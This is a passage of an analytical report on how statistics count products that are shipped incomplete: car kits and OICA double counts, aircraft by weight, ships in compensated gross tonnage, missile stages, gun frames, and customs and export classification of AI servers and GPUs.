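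Kits imported into Brazil count as Brazilian production once a plant there has assembled them. This is consistent with the final-assembly rule, which counts exported kits as production of the destination country. But the label "excluding CKD" could make readers think the Brazilian total contains no kit-built cars.

### Subtracting the double counts

Where national figures still overlap, OICA has deducted the overlap from its totals and listed the deductions as "double counts". In 2006 South Africa reported an output of 587,719 vehicles, and OICA deducted 107,344 of them from the total for Africa. It deducted another 38,527 for Egypt. This left an African total of 566,783, which is less than South Africa's output alone.

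Garcia and Cunha (2013), in *Veículos Comerciais Leves e Caminhões*, found the same oddity in OICA's 2011 figures for light commercial vehicles, which list 192,829 made in South Africa but only 148,221 in all of Africa. They explain that some countries count the kits they export, so OICA subtracts part of South Africa's declared output when it estimates the continent's total.

The deductions correct the regional totals but leave each country's figure unchanged. Adding up the African countries' figures for 2006 gives 712,654 vehicles, 26 percent more than OICA's total. It is safest to take regional totals from OICA and use the country figures only for comparisons that the overlap doesn't affect.

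A deduction can be large relative to a country's output. OICA's *World Motor Vehicle Production by Country and Type* subtracts 270,000 vehicles for Ukraine in 2008, when the country's reported output was 423,127. The table below compares several deductions with the output they apply to.

| Country and year | Reported output | Deduction | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2006 | 587,719 | 107,344 | 18.3% |
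| South Africa, 2008 | 562,965 | 103,100 | 18.3% |
| South Africa, 2009 | 373,923 | 65,920 | 17.6% |
| Ukraine, 2006 | 295,260 | 203,610 | 69.0% |
| Ukraine, 2008 | 423,127 | 270,000 | 63.8% |
| Ukraine, 2009 | 69,295 | 44,220 | 63.8% |
| Egypt, cars only, 2010 | 76,412 | 26,790 | 35.1% |
| Egypt, cars only, 2011 | 53,072 | 18,610 | 35.1% |
| Venezuela, cars only, 2010 | 73,757 | 60,308 | 81.8% |
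| Venezuela, cars only, 2011 | 69,115 | 56,520 | 81.8% |

Ukraine's output fell by 83.6 percent in 2009, and OICA's deduction fell by exactly the same percentage. Kit assembly and ordinary production are very unlikely to have shrunk at the same rate in such a severe slump. OICA probably reused the previous year's share, and judging by the figures for Egypt and Venezuela, it did the same there. These deductions are better treated as estimates than as counts of kits.

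OICA's coverage is also uneven. For 2006 it split the Ukrainian deduction by the kits' country of origin, with 103,700 from Russia and 83,830 from South Korea, but by 2008 it gave only a single worldwide figure. It subtracted 100,000 vehicles for Malaysia in 2006 and nothing in 2008, although Malaysian output had grown. The exporters may have stopped counting those kits, which would make a deduction unnecessary, or OICA may have lost its source.

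Two countries can also count the same vehicles when no kits are involved. OICA deducted 132,402 vehicles for Belgium and Germany in 2008 because both countries had counted cars from the same General Motors factory in Belgium. A footnote explains that Germany's official car figures included these cars.

These errors have little effect on the world total. The deductions for 2008 total about 744,000 vehicles, or roughly 1 percent of the 70.8 million that OICA reports. If they were off by half, the world total would change by about 0.5 percent. A 50 percent error in Ukraine's deduction alone would amount to 135,000 vehicles, almost a third of the country's reported output.

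### How complete a kit has to be

These corrections still leave open which shipments count as kits. A shipment could be anything from a crate of doors to a nearly complete car that lacks only its wheels and seats. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) uses value to decide, defining knocked-down sets as those worth less than 60 percent of a vehicle. This implies that a more valuable set counts as a vehicle. JAMA's figures include knocked-down sets until 1978, and it warns that this series does not link to the one that starts in 1979.

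For a car worth $20,000, the threshold would be $12,000. A kit worth $11,500 would not count as a vehicle, but adding a $1,000 gearbox would make it count as one. A carmaker that ships kits to its own subsidiary has some freedom to set the price, so it might move a kit across the threshold without changing the parts. Customs officials make a similar judgement when they decide whether to tax a set of parts as a car, which led to a World Trade Organization dispute over car parts.

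A threshold prevents both double counting and omissions only if the importing country applies the opposite rule. Suppose 120,000 of A's 200,000 kits are worth more than 60 percent of a car, so A counts them and reports 1,120,000 vehicles. If B counts everything it assembles, the total is 1.62 million. If B counts no kits, the total is 1.42 million. The total is the correct 1.5 million only if B counts just the 80,000 less valuable kits.

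Germany includes some kits in its production but doesn't publish a value threshold alongside the figures. KAMA's notes on its world table don't mention one either. According to MarkLines' *Germany* (2024), the 4,109,100 passenger cars Germany reported for 2024 include vehicles made from knocked-down parts for export to China and Belgium. If a country that counts kits as Germany does ships a kit to a country that counts the way Brazil does, both will report the same car.

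International definitions don't settle how to count vehicles shipped as kits. Destatis' *Production of passenger cars*, a page from Germany's statistics office, cites a United Nations definition that excludes cars "assembled from imported parts". Taken literally, this might exclude much of modern car production, since so many ordinary factories use some foreign components. The definition also doesn't match the page's listed data source, OICA, whose national figures include cars assembled from imported kits in Brazil, Ukraine and South Africa.

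Companies also have their own counting rules. Honda (2004) reported producing 1,170,941 cars in Japan in 2003, including CKD kits, and 1,797,375 abroad, excluding overseas CKD. If the overseas figure excludes every kit already counted in Japan, Honda's global total of 2,968,316 counts each car once.

Honda also reported 1,571,250 "KD sets" for the same year on a separate line. This is more than its Japanese production, so most of these sets can't be part of the Japanese figure. The difference is even larger for motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles, with 7.4 million sets compared with Japanese production of 667,370. The sets are probably parts shipped to overseas plants, which add local components and report the results as built-up vehicles. Counting the sets as additional cars would overstate Honda's global production by more than 50 percent.

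### Data needs and hidden value

Tracing each model to its place of final assembly requires the most information from manufacturers. They have to report output by model and plant, and state which units left as kits and where they went. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because OICA says its secretariat has no further data and refers requests for more detail to the national associations.

Deductions can work without model-level data if exporters report how many kits they have counted for each destination. The final-assembly rule needs even less data, since each plant reports the cars it finishes and exporters leave out their kits. A value threshold requires the values of each kit and the finished car it makes, and companies may prefer to keep those values confidential.

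The final-assembly rule is the most practical of these for counting cars, but it reveals little about where the work takes place. Brazil produced almost 1.9 million vehicles in the first eight months of 2026, 8.5 percent more than a year earlier. According to Veja's *A mudança na composição do mercado* (2026), two thirds of the nearly 150,000 additional vehicles came from SKD and CKD kits. Without the additional kits, growth would have been about 3 percent. An official who saw only the 8.5 percent figure might conclude that Brazil's parts suppliers were doing well, even though most of the additional vehicles had arrived as kits.

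Anfavea argues that assembling kits on a large scale threatens 69,000 jobs and could cost Brazilian parts makers up to 103 billion reais. Its members include Toyota, General Motors and Volkswagen, which compete with BYD, so these estimates need independent confirmation. But its complaint about the statistics is sound, because they count a car that Brazilian workers have welded, painted and fitted with local parts the same as one they have put together from a few large sections.

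Crediting cars to the country of manufacture hides the assembling country's contribution. In the example, the 200,000 cars assembled in B would disappear from its output, along with any local parts and labour that went into them. Deductions from a regional total remove the double counting, but they don't show how much of each car's value was added in each country. A 60 percent threshold takes value into account, but it counts a kit worth 61 percent of a car as a whole car and a kit worth 59 percent as nothing.

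The same problem would arise for AI servers assembled in several countries. A final-assembly rule would credit all 72 chips in an NVL72 rack to the country where an integrator completed the rack, even if every chip came from abroad. This would avoid counting the chips twice, but it would not show which country could make more of them.

Measuring value requires a separate figure for local content, the share of a product's components that comes from the country of assembly. BYD aims to make or buy in Brazil half of the components it uses at Camaçari by 1 January 2027. If it succeeds, far more of each car's value will come from Brazil, but production statistics will still count each car as one vehicle.

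## How aircraft, ships, firearms and missiles are counted when incomplete

Car statistics count every finished vehicle as one unit. Other industries need different rules because their products vary too much in size or because their unfinished parts also matter. Statisticians have measured aircraft production by weight and shipbuilding by the work needed to build the ships. Arms-control treaties count one stage as a whole missile, and American law treats one part of a gun as a gun. In 2022 a US agency adopted a rule that also counts some kits of gun parts as guns if a buyer can finish them quickly.

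### Aircraft by weight

American factories built more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, nearly 16 times as many as in 1940. Measured by weight, including spare parts, output grew 45-fold, from 24.6 million to 1,101 million pounds, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces.

Total weight grew faster than the number of aircraft because the average aircraft became much heavier. Sinclair (2017), in an online summary of a 1946 US government report, says that small trainers made up 45 percent of the aircraft built in 1940 and bombers 20 percent. By 1944 trainers had fallen to 8 percent and bombers had risen to 36 percent. A unit count treats a 2,500-pound trainer and a 17,400-pound bomber as equal.

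The official measure was airframe weight, the empty weight of an aircraft minus ten items:

- engines
- propeller assemblies
- wheels, brakes and tyres
- auxiliary power plants
- powered gun turrets
- radio sets
- starters
- batteries
- generators
- turbo-superchargers

Engines and propellers came from specialised plants with their own production figures, so leaving them out avoided counting their weight twice. Britain used a similar measure called structure weight. Anyone comparing the two countries has to check that both figures exclude the same equipment.

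Leonard Levenson of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics argued in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) for measuring aircraft production by weight rather than by number of aircraft. His monthly figures show how far the two measures can diverge.

| | January 1941 | December 1943 | August 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accepted | 1,012 | 8,802 | 7,937 |
| Weight accepted, with spares (million pounds) | 3.4 | 86.4 | 93.9 |
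| Workers, including subcontractors | 162,200 | 1,167,900 | 973,300 |
| Workers per aircraft | 160 | 133 | 123 |
| Pounds per worker | 21 | 74 | 96 |

Between December 1943 and August 1944, the number of aircraft produced fell by 10 percent while their total weight rose by 9 percent. An official who looked only at units would have thought output was shrinking. Over the whole period, output per worker rose by about 30 percent measured in number of aircraft, but more than fourfold measured in pounds.

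Spare parts complicate the comparison because the weight figures include them and the unit figures don't. Dividing weight by units gives 11,831 pounds per aircraft for August 1944, which is too high for the aircraft alone. Sinclair puts spares at 12.6 percent of the airframe plants' output by weight in 1944. If that share also held in August, the average aircraft weighed about 10,300 pounds. The spares made in 1944 weighed as much as 14,000 average aircraft.

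The same share provides a check on the annual total. Subtracting 12.6 percent from 1,101 million pounds leaves 962 million, and multiplying 96,000 aircraft by Sinclair's average of 9,992 pounds gives 959 million. The close match suggests that both sources define weight the same way, though they probably draw on the same official records.

Weight is also convenient when many firms contribute to one aircraft. Subcontractors produced about 30 percent of the airframe weight during the war, and some car factories made whole wing sections. The figures cover finished aircraft and spares that the government had accepted, so each wing section was counted once, no matter which firm made it.

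Measuring output by weight also makes it possible to compare factories with very different products. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run produced 92 million pounds of airframes in 1944, nearly as much as all of Japan, according to *World War II*, a history on the website GlobalSecurity. That was 8 to 10 percent of the American total by weight, depending on whether the plant's figure includes spares, but the plant's share was below 6 percent by number of aircraft.

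Counting a major component, such as engines, instead of aircraft would have overstated aircraft production from 1940 to 1945 by about 65 percent, even after dividing by the number of engines per aircraft. Sinclair estimates that new aircraft built in those years needed about 492,000 engines, but American plants made 813,000. Many of the extra engines were replacements or exports.

Airframe weight is a poor measure of labour. At the Douglas plant in Santa Monica, the same model of C-54 transport took 142,100 hours of work in January 1943 and 62,600 a year later. Heavier aircraft also don't need proportionally more work. In January 1944 a B-17 bomber took about twice as many hours as a P-47 fighter, while the average bomber that year weighed three times as much as the average fighter.

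Weight also doesn't show whether an aircraft was ready for combat. After the government had accepted them, many aircraft went to modification centres, where workers added guns, armour or radios to suit a particular theatre of war. The production figures already counted these aircraft as complete, but the modifications could take anywhere from a dozen hours to many hundreds, and the centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

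### Ships by work content

Gross tonnage, the usual measure of a ship's size, reflects the volume the ship encloses. But a yard puts far more work into each ton of a passenger ship, with its cabins, kitchens and wiring, than into each ton of a tanker, with its large, simple tanks. Compensated gross tonnage (CGT) corrects for this difference in work. Shipbuilders' associations in Europe and Japan introduced it in 1968, and the OECD later adopted it.

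The current formula took effect in 2007 and appears in the OECD's *A New Compensated Gross Ton (CGT) System* (2006):

CGT = A × GT^B

GT is the ship's gross tonnage. A depends on the type of ship, and B reflects how the work grows with size. The OECD's example is a passenger ship of 3,950 gross tons, for which A is 49 and B is 0.67. Raising 3,950 to the power of 0.67 gives 256.87, and multiplying that by 49 gives 12,587 CGT.

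Applying the formula to five ships of 50,000 gross tons shows how much the type matters.

| Type of ship | A | B | CGT at 50,000 gross tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk carrier | 29 | 0.61 | 21,300 |
| Oil tanker | 48 | 0.57 | 22,900 |
| Container ship | 19 | 0.68 | 29,800 |
| Liquefied gas (LNG) carrier | 32 | 0.68 | 50,200 |
| Passenger ship | 49 | 0.67 | 68,900 |

B is always below 1 because larger ships take less work per ton to build. Doubling a tanker's size from 50,000 to 100,000 gross tons raises its CGT by only 48 percent.

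The previous system multiplied tonnage by a fixed coefficient for each size class, so CGT changed suddenly at the boundaries between classes. If a yard planned a passenger ship of 3,950 gross tons and delivered it at 4,030, its CGT fell from 23,700 to 16,120. Under the new formula, the same change raises CGT by about 1.4 percent. But switching to the formula also cut the planned ship's CGT by almost half, so a single yard's figures from before and after 2007 may not be comparable.

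CGT works best for large totals. The OECD expects the formula to come within about 15 percent of the correct workload for an individual ship, and it assumes that the errors largely cancel out across many ships. They don't cancel when they all run in the same direction, as they do when a yard builds a series of ships to the same design. Workers get faster with repetition, and in the OECD's data the tenth ship takes about 66 percent of the work of the first, but CGT gives every ship the workload of a first ship. On the OECD's curve, a series of ten takes as much labour as 7.8 first ships but counts as ten.

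Outsourcing is a more serious problem for comparing yards. Some shipyards make most of a vessel themselves, while others buy large steel sections or even the entire hull. The OECD uses the term "production depth" for the share of work that a yard does itself. Compensated gross tonnage (CGT) is calculated for the finished ship, and the OECD's guide has no rule for dividing it between the yard that built the hull and the yard that completed the ship.

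Suppose one yard builds the 12,587-CGT passenger ship from scratch in a year with 500 workers. Another yard buys the hull and finishes an identical ship in a year with 300. The first yard produces 25 CGT per worker and the second produces 42, so the second looks two thirds more efficient even if its workers are no faster. The OECD warns against this comparison. If the hull builder also reports the full 12,587 CGT, the total includes the second ship twice.

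Splitting the tonnage between the yards in proportion to hours worked would solve both problems. If the finishing yard did 60 percent of the work, it would get 7,552 CGT and the hull builder would get 5,035. But this requires labour records from both yards, and CGT exists largely because such records are hard to obtain.

### Solar power at successive stages

Solar industry statistics report output in the same unit, watts, at all three stages of manufacturing. Factories slice silicon into thin wafers, process the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and connect the cells into modules, the panels that people install on roofs.

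Suppose the world makes 100 gigawatts of wafers, 94 gigawatts of cells and 90 gigawatts of modules in one year. Adding them gives 284 gigawatts, but the world has made only 90 gigawatts of usable panels. If each stage took place in a different country, all three countries could report their output accurately, and each could plausibly claim to make nearly all the world's solar equipment.

Comparing the three figures shows that six gigawatts of wafers are missing from the cell count. They may be broken, in storage or still in a cell factory. A country that makes 80 percent of the wafers but 30 percent of the modules depends on others for assembly, which a single national total would not show.

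Watts mean something different at each stage, though. A module's rating is the power it can deliver under standard test conditions. A wafer generates no power, so its wattage is a forecast of the finished cell's power. Ten billion wafers count as 80 gigawatts if each becomes an 8-watt cell. If better cell designs raise that to 8.4 watts, the same number of wafers counts as 84 gigawatts, and wafer output appears to grow by 5 percent. Counting AI dies, packages and servers in H100-equivalents would carry the same risks.

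### One part that stands for the whole

A long-range ballistic missile usually has two or three stages, each with its own rocket motor, and its owner may store them separately. Under the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, only the first stage of a missile stored this way is counted, and it counts as one missile. A fully assembled missile also counts as one.

A depot with 10 first stages, 14 second stages and 12 third stages counts as holding 10 missiles under the treaty. Moving the second stages to another depot does not change either depot's count. The rule prevents double counting without anyone having to work out which stages belong together. The first stage is a sensible choice because it is normally the largest and hardest to hide.

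The count can still differ from the number of missiles that would fly. If the depot had only six second stages, it would count as ten missiles, but its owner could assemble only six. An inspector who found 50 upper stages and no first stages would record no missiles, even though the owner lacked only the first stages.

Counting one object in place of another becomes less accurate when the second object can be removed. Under the original START treaty, an empty silo could still count as a deployed launcher. The US State Department's fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* lists 96 launch tubes on four converted submarines that still counted, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles. The successor treaty, New START, entered into force in 2011 and limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.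 Counting those 96 tubes would have taken up 12 percent of that limit.

New START counted each heavy bomber as one nuclear warhead, although the aircraft could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Sixty bombers counted as 60 warheads but could have carried as many as 1,200. The United States and Russia normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the aircraft, and the negotiators settled for a number that both sides could verify.

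Under the US Gun Control Act of 1968, a firearm's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, is legally a firearm even without the rest of the gun. Licensed manufacturers must put the serial number on this part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains. A 1938 law had covered "any part or parts" of a gun, so a barrel and a trigger could each be a firearm.

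Under the 1968 rule, a crate with 100 complete rifles, 100 loose receivers and 300 barrels contains 200 firearms. The barrels don't count. If a gunsmith later builds the loose receivers into rifles, a total of receivers sold and rifles completed would count each of those guns twice, but matching serial numbers would reveal the overlap.

This rule depends on the designated part being hard to make. In 1968 the equipment for making a gun at home was too expensive for most people. Cheaper tools and strong plastics later let companies sell almost finished frames without serial numbers, which buyers could complete themselves. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

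### Kits that a buyer can readily finish

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Gun Control Act, responded in 2022 with a rule under which a kit would count as a firearm if a buyer could "readily" turn it into a working gun. To decide this, ATF would consider the time, skill and equipment required and whether any missing parts were easy to get. The rule treated partly finished frames and receivers similarly but excluded raw castings and unmachined blocks.

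Gun makers and owners sued before the rule took effect, and two lower courts sided with them. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (March 2025), the US Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion centred on Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part needed for a pistol. A person who had never seen such a kit before assembled it in 21 minutes with common tools. The law defines a firearm as a weapon that can fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to do so. The Court therefore had to decide whether an unassembled kit could be a weapon and whether it could be converted easily enough.

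On the first question, Gorsuch argued that people often use the name of a manufactured object before it is finished, as long as its purpose is clear. For example, they call something they bought from IKEA a table while it is still in the box. He also argued that the law expressly counts starter guns, which normally fire blanks, as weapons, and that since it covers weapons that need conversion, Congress must have meant to include some that don't work yet.

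Gorsuch also used the starter gun as the standard for the second question. A person without special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour. The Polymer80 kit requires no more time, skill or equipment, so he concluded that it must qualify too.

Gorsuch applied similar reasoning to an unfinished Polymer80 frame. A novice could remove its extra plastic tabs and drill the missing holes within minutes. He noted that the law requires serial numbers on the frames of some incomplete weapons, so "frame" must include some unfinished ones. ATF had also regulated certain unfinished frames for decades, and the challengers said they did not object to that practice.

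The majority set no general threshold. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The challengers had argued that the law could never cover kits or unfinished frames, so one example of each that it did cover was enough to reject their challenge. The ruling left open which less complete products ATF may regulate.

Justice Clarence Thomas thought that even the Polymer80 products fell outside the law. He argued that an object someone must convert into a frame is not yet a frame. Congress had written "readily be converted" into the definition of a weapon but left it out of the clause on frames and receivers, and ATF itself had relied on that difference in court in 2021. He also rejected the comparison with a disassembled rifle, which normally has a working frame or receiver and only needs assembly.

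He objected to ATF considering the tools and instructions packed with a part, which matters for any count because identical parts could then be classified differently. He reproduced an ATF illustration of two unfinished receivers in the same condition, one of them packed with drill bits and a jig (a guide for drilling the holes). Under the rule, only the receiver with the jig was a firearm. The majority declined to decide whether ATF could consider such accessories.

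Thomas also warned that the reasoning might turn millions of AR-15 owners into criminals, because the law on machine guns covers machine gun receivers and owners can convert an AR-15 to automatic fire fairly easily. Gorsuch replied that the machine gun law was worded differently and that the government did not classify AR-15 receivers as machine gun receivers.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent was mainly about procedure. He agreed that the law covered the two Polymer80 products but doubted that one lawful application should be enough to uphold a whole regulation. The parties had hardly discussed that test, so he would have asked for further argument or sent the case back.

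Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, acknowledged that the boundary was "not entirely clear" and that sellers acting in good faith might struggle to find it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought this was less of a problem because manufacturers can send ATF a sample and ask for a decision. To count output, somebody therefore has to classify each product individually, and the total may change when a seller removes a tool from the package.

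### What makes each rule workable

The suitable rule depends on what varies between products, which parts are hard to replace and what the counter can observe.

| Rule | Features that make it workable | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Products use similar materials and methods but differ greatly in size | Weight per model, with a fixed list of exclusions and separate figures for spares |
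| Work content | Type and size predict labour well, and the total covers many products | Coefficients based on labour records, plus each producer's share of the work |
| Designated part | Every product contains exactly one, and nobody can easily make or replace it | A count of that part, ideally with serial numbers |
| Readiness | Finishing takes little time or skill, and the parts have an obvious purpose | The contents of each kit and a test of how long completion takes |

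AI hardware meets some of these conditions. Weight would be a bad measure because much of a server rack is metal, cables and cooling equipment. H100-equivalents are closer to work content, although they weight a chip by its performance rather than by the labour needed to make it.

The package is a reasonable designated part for counting chips, because making one requires specialised machinery and a buyer can't easily produce one from loose parts. As with missiles, the weakness is that a country with a large die bank and plenty of HBM would have no chips under this rule until it packaged them.

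A readiness test would classify incomplete hardware by how easily its owner could finish it. A technician can slide a finished tray into a compatible rack, so a shipment of trays without racks could reasonably count as computers. Turning dies and memory stacks into packages takes a specialised plant and weeks of work, so those parts would fail the test in most countries. They might pass in a country with idle packaging lines, so the classification would depend on the owner's factories as well as the goods.

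## How customs and export law classify parts and count quantities

Customs officials decide whether a set of parts counts as the finished product. Their decision determines the import duty and the category in which the goods appear in trade statistics. Export-control officials decide whether the goods contain a chip powerful enough to need a licence, and sometimes how many such chips may leave the country. Because the two tests differ, a board with a powerful GPU can be a computer part under customs law and a controlled item under export law.

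### The essential character test

Most countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, a list of numbered product headings from the World Customs Organization. The first six digits of a code mean the same in every country that uses the system, and each country can add more digits for its own tariffs and statistics. Officials first classify a product by the wording of the headings and their legal notes, then apply further rules of interpretation if those don't determine the code.

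Under General Interpretative Rule 2(a), an unfinished article falls under the heading for the finished one if it already has the finished article's "essential character". A complete article that arrives unassembled also falls under that heading. The World Customs Organization gives the example of a bicycle without a saddle and tyres, which still counts as a bicycle. A dismantled bicycle also counts as one if all its components arrive together.

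The rule applies to goods "as presented", meaning in the state in which they reach customs. If a factory ships 100 bicycles without saddles and sends the saddles a week later, the trade statistics will show 100 bicycles and 100 saddles, so the bicycle count is correct. If it ships 100 bare frames first and all the other parts a week later, neither shipment might have the essential character of a bicycle. The statistics could then show no bicycles, although the buyer can build 100.

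Rule 2(a) sets no numerical threshold for essential character. More than half the respondents in a study of the Harmonized System found the general rules hard to apply, according to an interim report from the Canadian customs brokers' society CSCB. Some also called the term "essential character" subjective.

### China's 60 percent threshold

China tried to make the test more precise for cars. Its import duty averaged 25 percent on complete vehicles and 10 percent on parts, which gave carmakers a reason to import cars as kits of parts. In 2004 and 2005 the government introduced three measures that put a 25 percent charge on imported parts "characterized as complete vehicles", according to the World Trade Organization appeals body's report on the dispute (WTO Appellate Body, 2008).

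Under one criterion, imported parts counted as a complete vehicle if they made up at least 60 percent of the finished vehicle's value, according to Gasgoo's *WTO upholds ruling on Chinese auto parts*. Other criteria were based on combinations of major assemblies, such as an imported body and an imported engine.

A manufacturer that used $11,900 of imported parts in a $20,000 car owed 10 percent of the parts' value, or $1,190. With another $100 of imported parts, it owed 25 percent of $12,000, or $3,000.

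Under the Chinese test, officials also added together parts from separate shipments if they went into the same car model, such as engines imported one month and gearboxes the next. Customs did not hold the parts at the port. The manufacturer paid the charge only after it had assembled the cars and a government verification centre had checked how much of each model was imported.

The European Communities, the United States and Canada challenged the measures at the WTO. China argued that the charge was a customs duty. It said that Rule 2(a) allowed it to charge parts with the essential character of vehicles the vehicle rate that it had agreed with other WTO members. The complainants argued that the charge was an internal tax on goods already inside the country. WTO rules forbid taxing imported goods more heavily than similar domestic ones, and Chinese-made parts did not incur the charge.

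A WTO panel sided with the complainants in July 2008. It reasoned that a customs duty has to depend on the condition of goods when they are imported, whereas China's charge on imported auto parts depended on what a manufacturer later built with them. Rule 2(a) did not help China, because the words "as presented" also tie classification to the time of import. The panel therefore found, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Automobile Parts*, that imported parts faced a higher internal charge than similar domestic parts. Canada added on appeal that classification determines which duty applies to a product, but not whether a charge is a duty.

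The Appellate Body upheld this finding in December 2008. It considered that the charge could not be an ordinary customs duty, according to the summary *The AB Report on China-Auto Parts* (2008).

China won on one point, the treatment of complete kits. When it joined the WTO, it said that any separate tariff lines it created for knocked-down kits would have a rate of no more than 10 percent. The panel found that the measures had in effect created such lines at a higher rate, but the Appellate Body overturned that finding. The ruling therefore left open the possibility of taxing a complete kit as a car if its parts arrive together, as the second half of Rule 2(a) also suggests.

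The method China unsuccessfully defended is more useful for counting AI hardware than the one that prevailed. It matched parts from separate shipments to finished products, which is impossible with border statistics. But it required an authority inside the country with access to manufacturers' records. The panel also objected to the paperwork itself, because it caused long delays and discouraged manufacturers from using imported parts. A government that required detailed reports only on imported AI chips could face a similar complaint. Requiring the same reports on domestic chips would reduce that risk. Trade law also has a security exception, which China did not use in its defence.

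### What makes a server a computer

AI hardware falls mainly under four codes of the Harmonized System.

| Code | Goods covered | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers in the form of integrated circuits | A packaged GPU that is not yet on a board |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | A GPU board, or a server without a processor |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | A compute tray or a complete rack |
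| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Attached devices that are not processing, storage, input or output units |

The legal notes define a computer, or "automatic data processing machine", by what it can do. It must store a program and the data the program needs, let its user program it freely, carry out the arithmetic the user specifies, and run a program that makes logical decisions without human help. US officials have long treated the central processor as the part that gives a machine the character of a computer.

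U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applied this test to two Hitachi servers in its ruling *The tariff classification of incomplete data processing server units from Japan* (2005). Each server would arrive with a housing, a motherboard, a power supply, memory and fans, but Hitachi planned to ship the boards that held the CPUs separately. CBP described the CPU as "the heart" of a computer and ruled that the incomplete servers were only parts.

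In a companion ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection found that the separate CPU boards did not have the essential character of a server either. If Hitachi shipped 100 servers this way, the trade statistics would show at least 200 computer parts and no computers. If Hitachi had packed each CPU board in the same shipment as its server, the two might have counted as one unassembled computer.

Two rulings from 2019 show that the processor matters more to classification than the rest of the machine. In *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2019), CBP put a bare motherboard with a processor under 8471.50, the code for processing units. The importer then asked for the same code for two nearly complete servers. Both had an enclosure, a motherboard, a power supply, cables and a circuit board for connecting drives, and one also had a network card, but neither had a processor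 or memory. In *The tariff classification of incomplete automatic data processing machines* (2019), CBP refused and classified them as parts under 8473.30.

GPUs don't affect a product's customs classification the way CPUs do. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (January 2026), the US Court of International Trade considered the CMP 170HX, an Nvidia board for mining cryptocurrency that uses the same GPU design, the GA100, as Nvidia's A100. Judge Lisa Wang ruled that the board was a computer part because it could do nothing until it was connected to a machine with a CPU.

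The government wanted to classify the board under a residual code for parts of other electrical machines. It argued that Atlas Power's servers were not computers because their custom operating system could only mine cryptocurrency. But the government's own expert acknowledged that the owner could install a different operating system, and that adding the boards would not stop the machine from running a spreadsheet. Wang concluded that the servers were computers, which made the boards parts of computers.

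Atlas Power also sought an exemption from the 25 percent US tariff on Chinese goods. The exempt categories included "unfinished logic boards". The court found that the company's boards did not qualify because they already contained everything they needed to work inside a computer, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *Cryptocurrency Mining Chips Not Excluded from China Tariffs, CIT Rules* (2026). The board was therefore legally both a finished product and a part of the next assembly.

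Dedicated AI hardware can also count as a part. In *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) classified an accelerator from the American company SambaNova under 8473.30. The unit connects to a host server and speeds up machine-learning work, according to an earlier version of the ruling, which CBP replaced because of a clerical error.

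The boundary between a part and a unit is less clear for plug-in boards. HMRC, the British tax authority, classified a plug-in video board under heading 8471, which covers computers and their units (*Information for ruling 600013700*). That board was not an AI accelerator, so the ruling doesn't show how Britain would classify one, but it suggests that a search of several countries' import records for GPU boards should cover 8471.80 as well as 8473.30.

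### One code for a rack and its trays

The CPU rule is easier to apply to the newest AI servers, because each compute tray already contains CPUs. In March 2026, CBP ruled on a GB300 NVL72 rack that the Taiwanese contractor Pegatron planned to assemble in Mexico (*The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, 2026). Workers there would put the 18 Taiwanese trays into a rack, connect and fill the cooling system, add power and network equipment, run the cables and test the rack.

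CBP classified both the tray entering Mexico and the finished rack entering the United States under 8471.50. If Pegatron assembled 1,000 racks, Mexico would import 18,000 processing units and the United States would import 1,000, though both figures represent the same 72,000 GPUs. A reader who assumed that "processing unit" meant the same thing in both countries' statistics might conclude that 17,000 had stayed in Mexico.

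The rack also has two origins under customs rules. CBP treated it as Taiwanese when applying extra US tariffs on particular countries, because the trays do the essential processing and the work in Mexico does not turn them into a new product. But the rack also qualified for preferential treatment under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, because a special provision counts digital processing units as North American when they arrive from a member country. A researcher who inferred the hardware's origin from the preferential treatment would wrongly attribute 72 Taiwanese-made GPUs to Mexico.

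Other machines under 8471.50 contain far fewer GPUs. *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* covers a Dell server that can hold up to six, and *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) covers a small AMD motherboard whose main chip combines a CPU and a GPU. One unit under this code can therefore contain 72 data-centre GPUs or none.

Countries can add digits to separate such products, but the longer US codes in these rulings don't separate them. CBP gave the full NVL72 rack the ten-digit code 8471.50.0150 in March 2026, and gave the small AMD motherboard the same code in July. The parts code 8473.30.5100 likewise covers both SambaNova's accelerator, an advanced AI system, and the 2019 servers, which had no processors or memory, so a unit imported under it could be either. The US tariff lists printed circuit assemblies such as the Atlas Power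 boards separately from other computer parts, but that line also covers ordinary boards.

### Export controls follow the chip

US export controls on AI hardware depend on a chip's performance, not on whether the product around it is complete. Entry 3A090 of the US control list covers chips above certain performance thresholds, measured mainly by total processing performance (TPP). Entry 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain such chips, so a controlled GPU is still controlled, under a different entry, after it is mounted on a board or built into a server.

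The table compares the two systems for hardware at different levels of assembly. The last column covers only these two entries, and other export rules may still apply.

| Product | Customs classification | AI export control |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled GPU package | Processor (8542.31) | Chip (3A090) |
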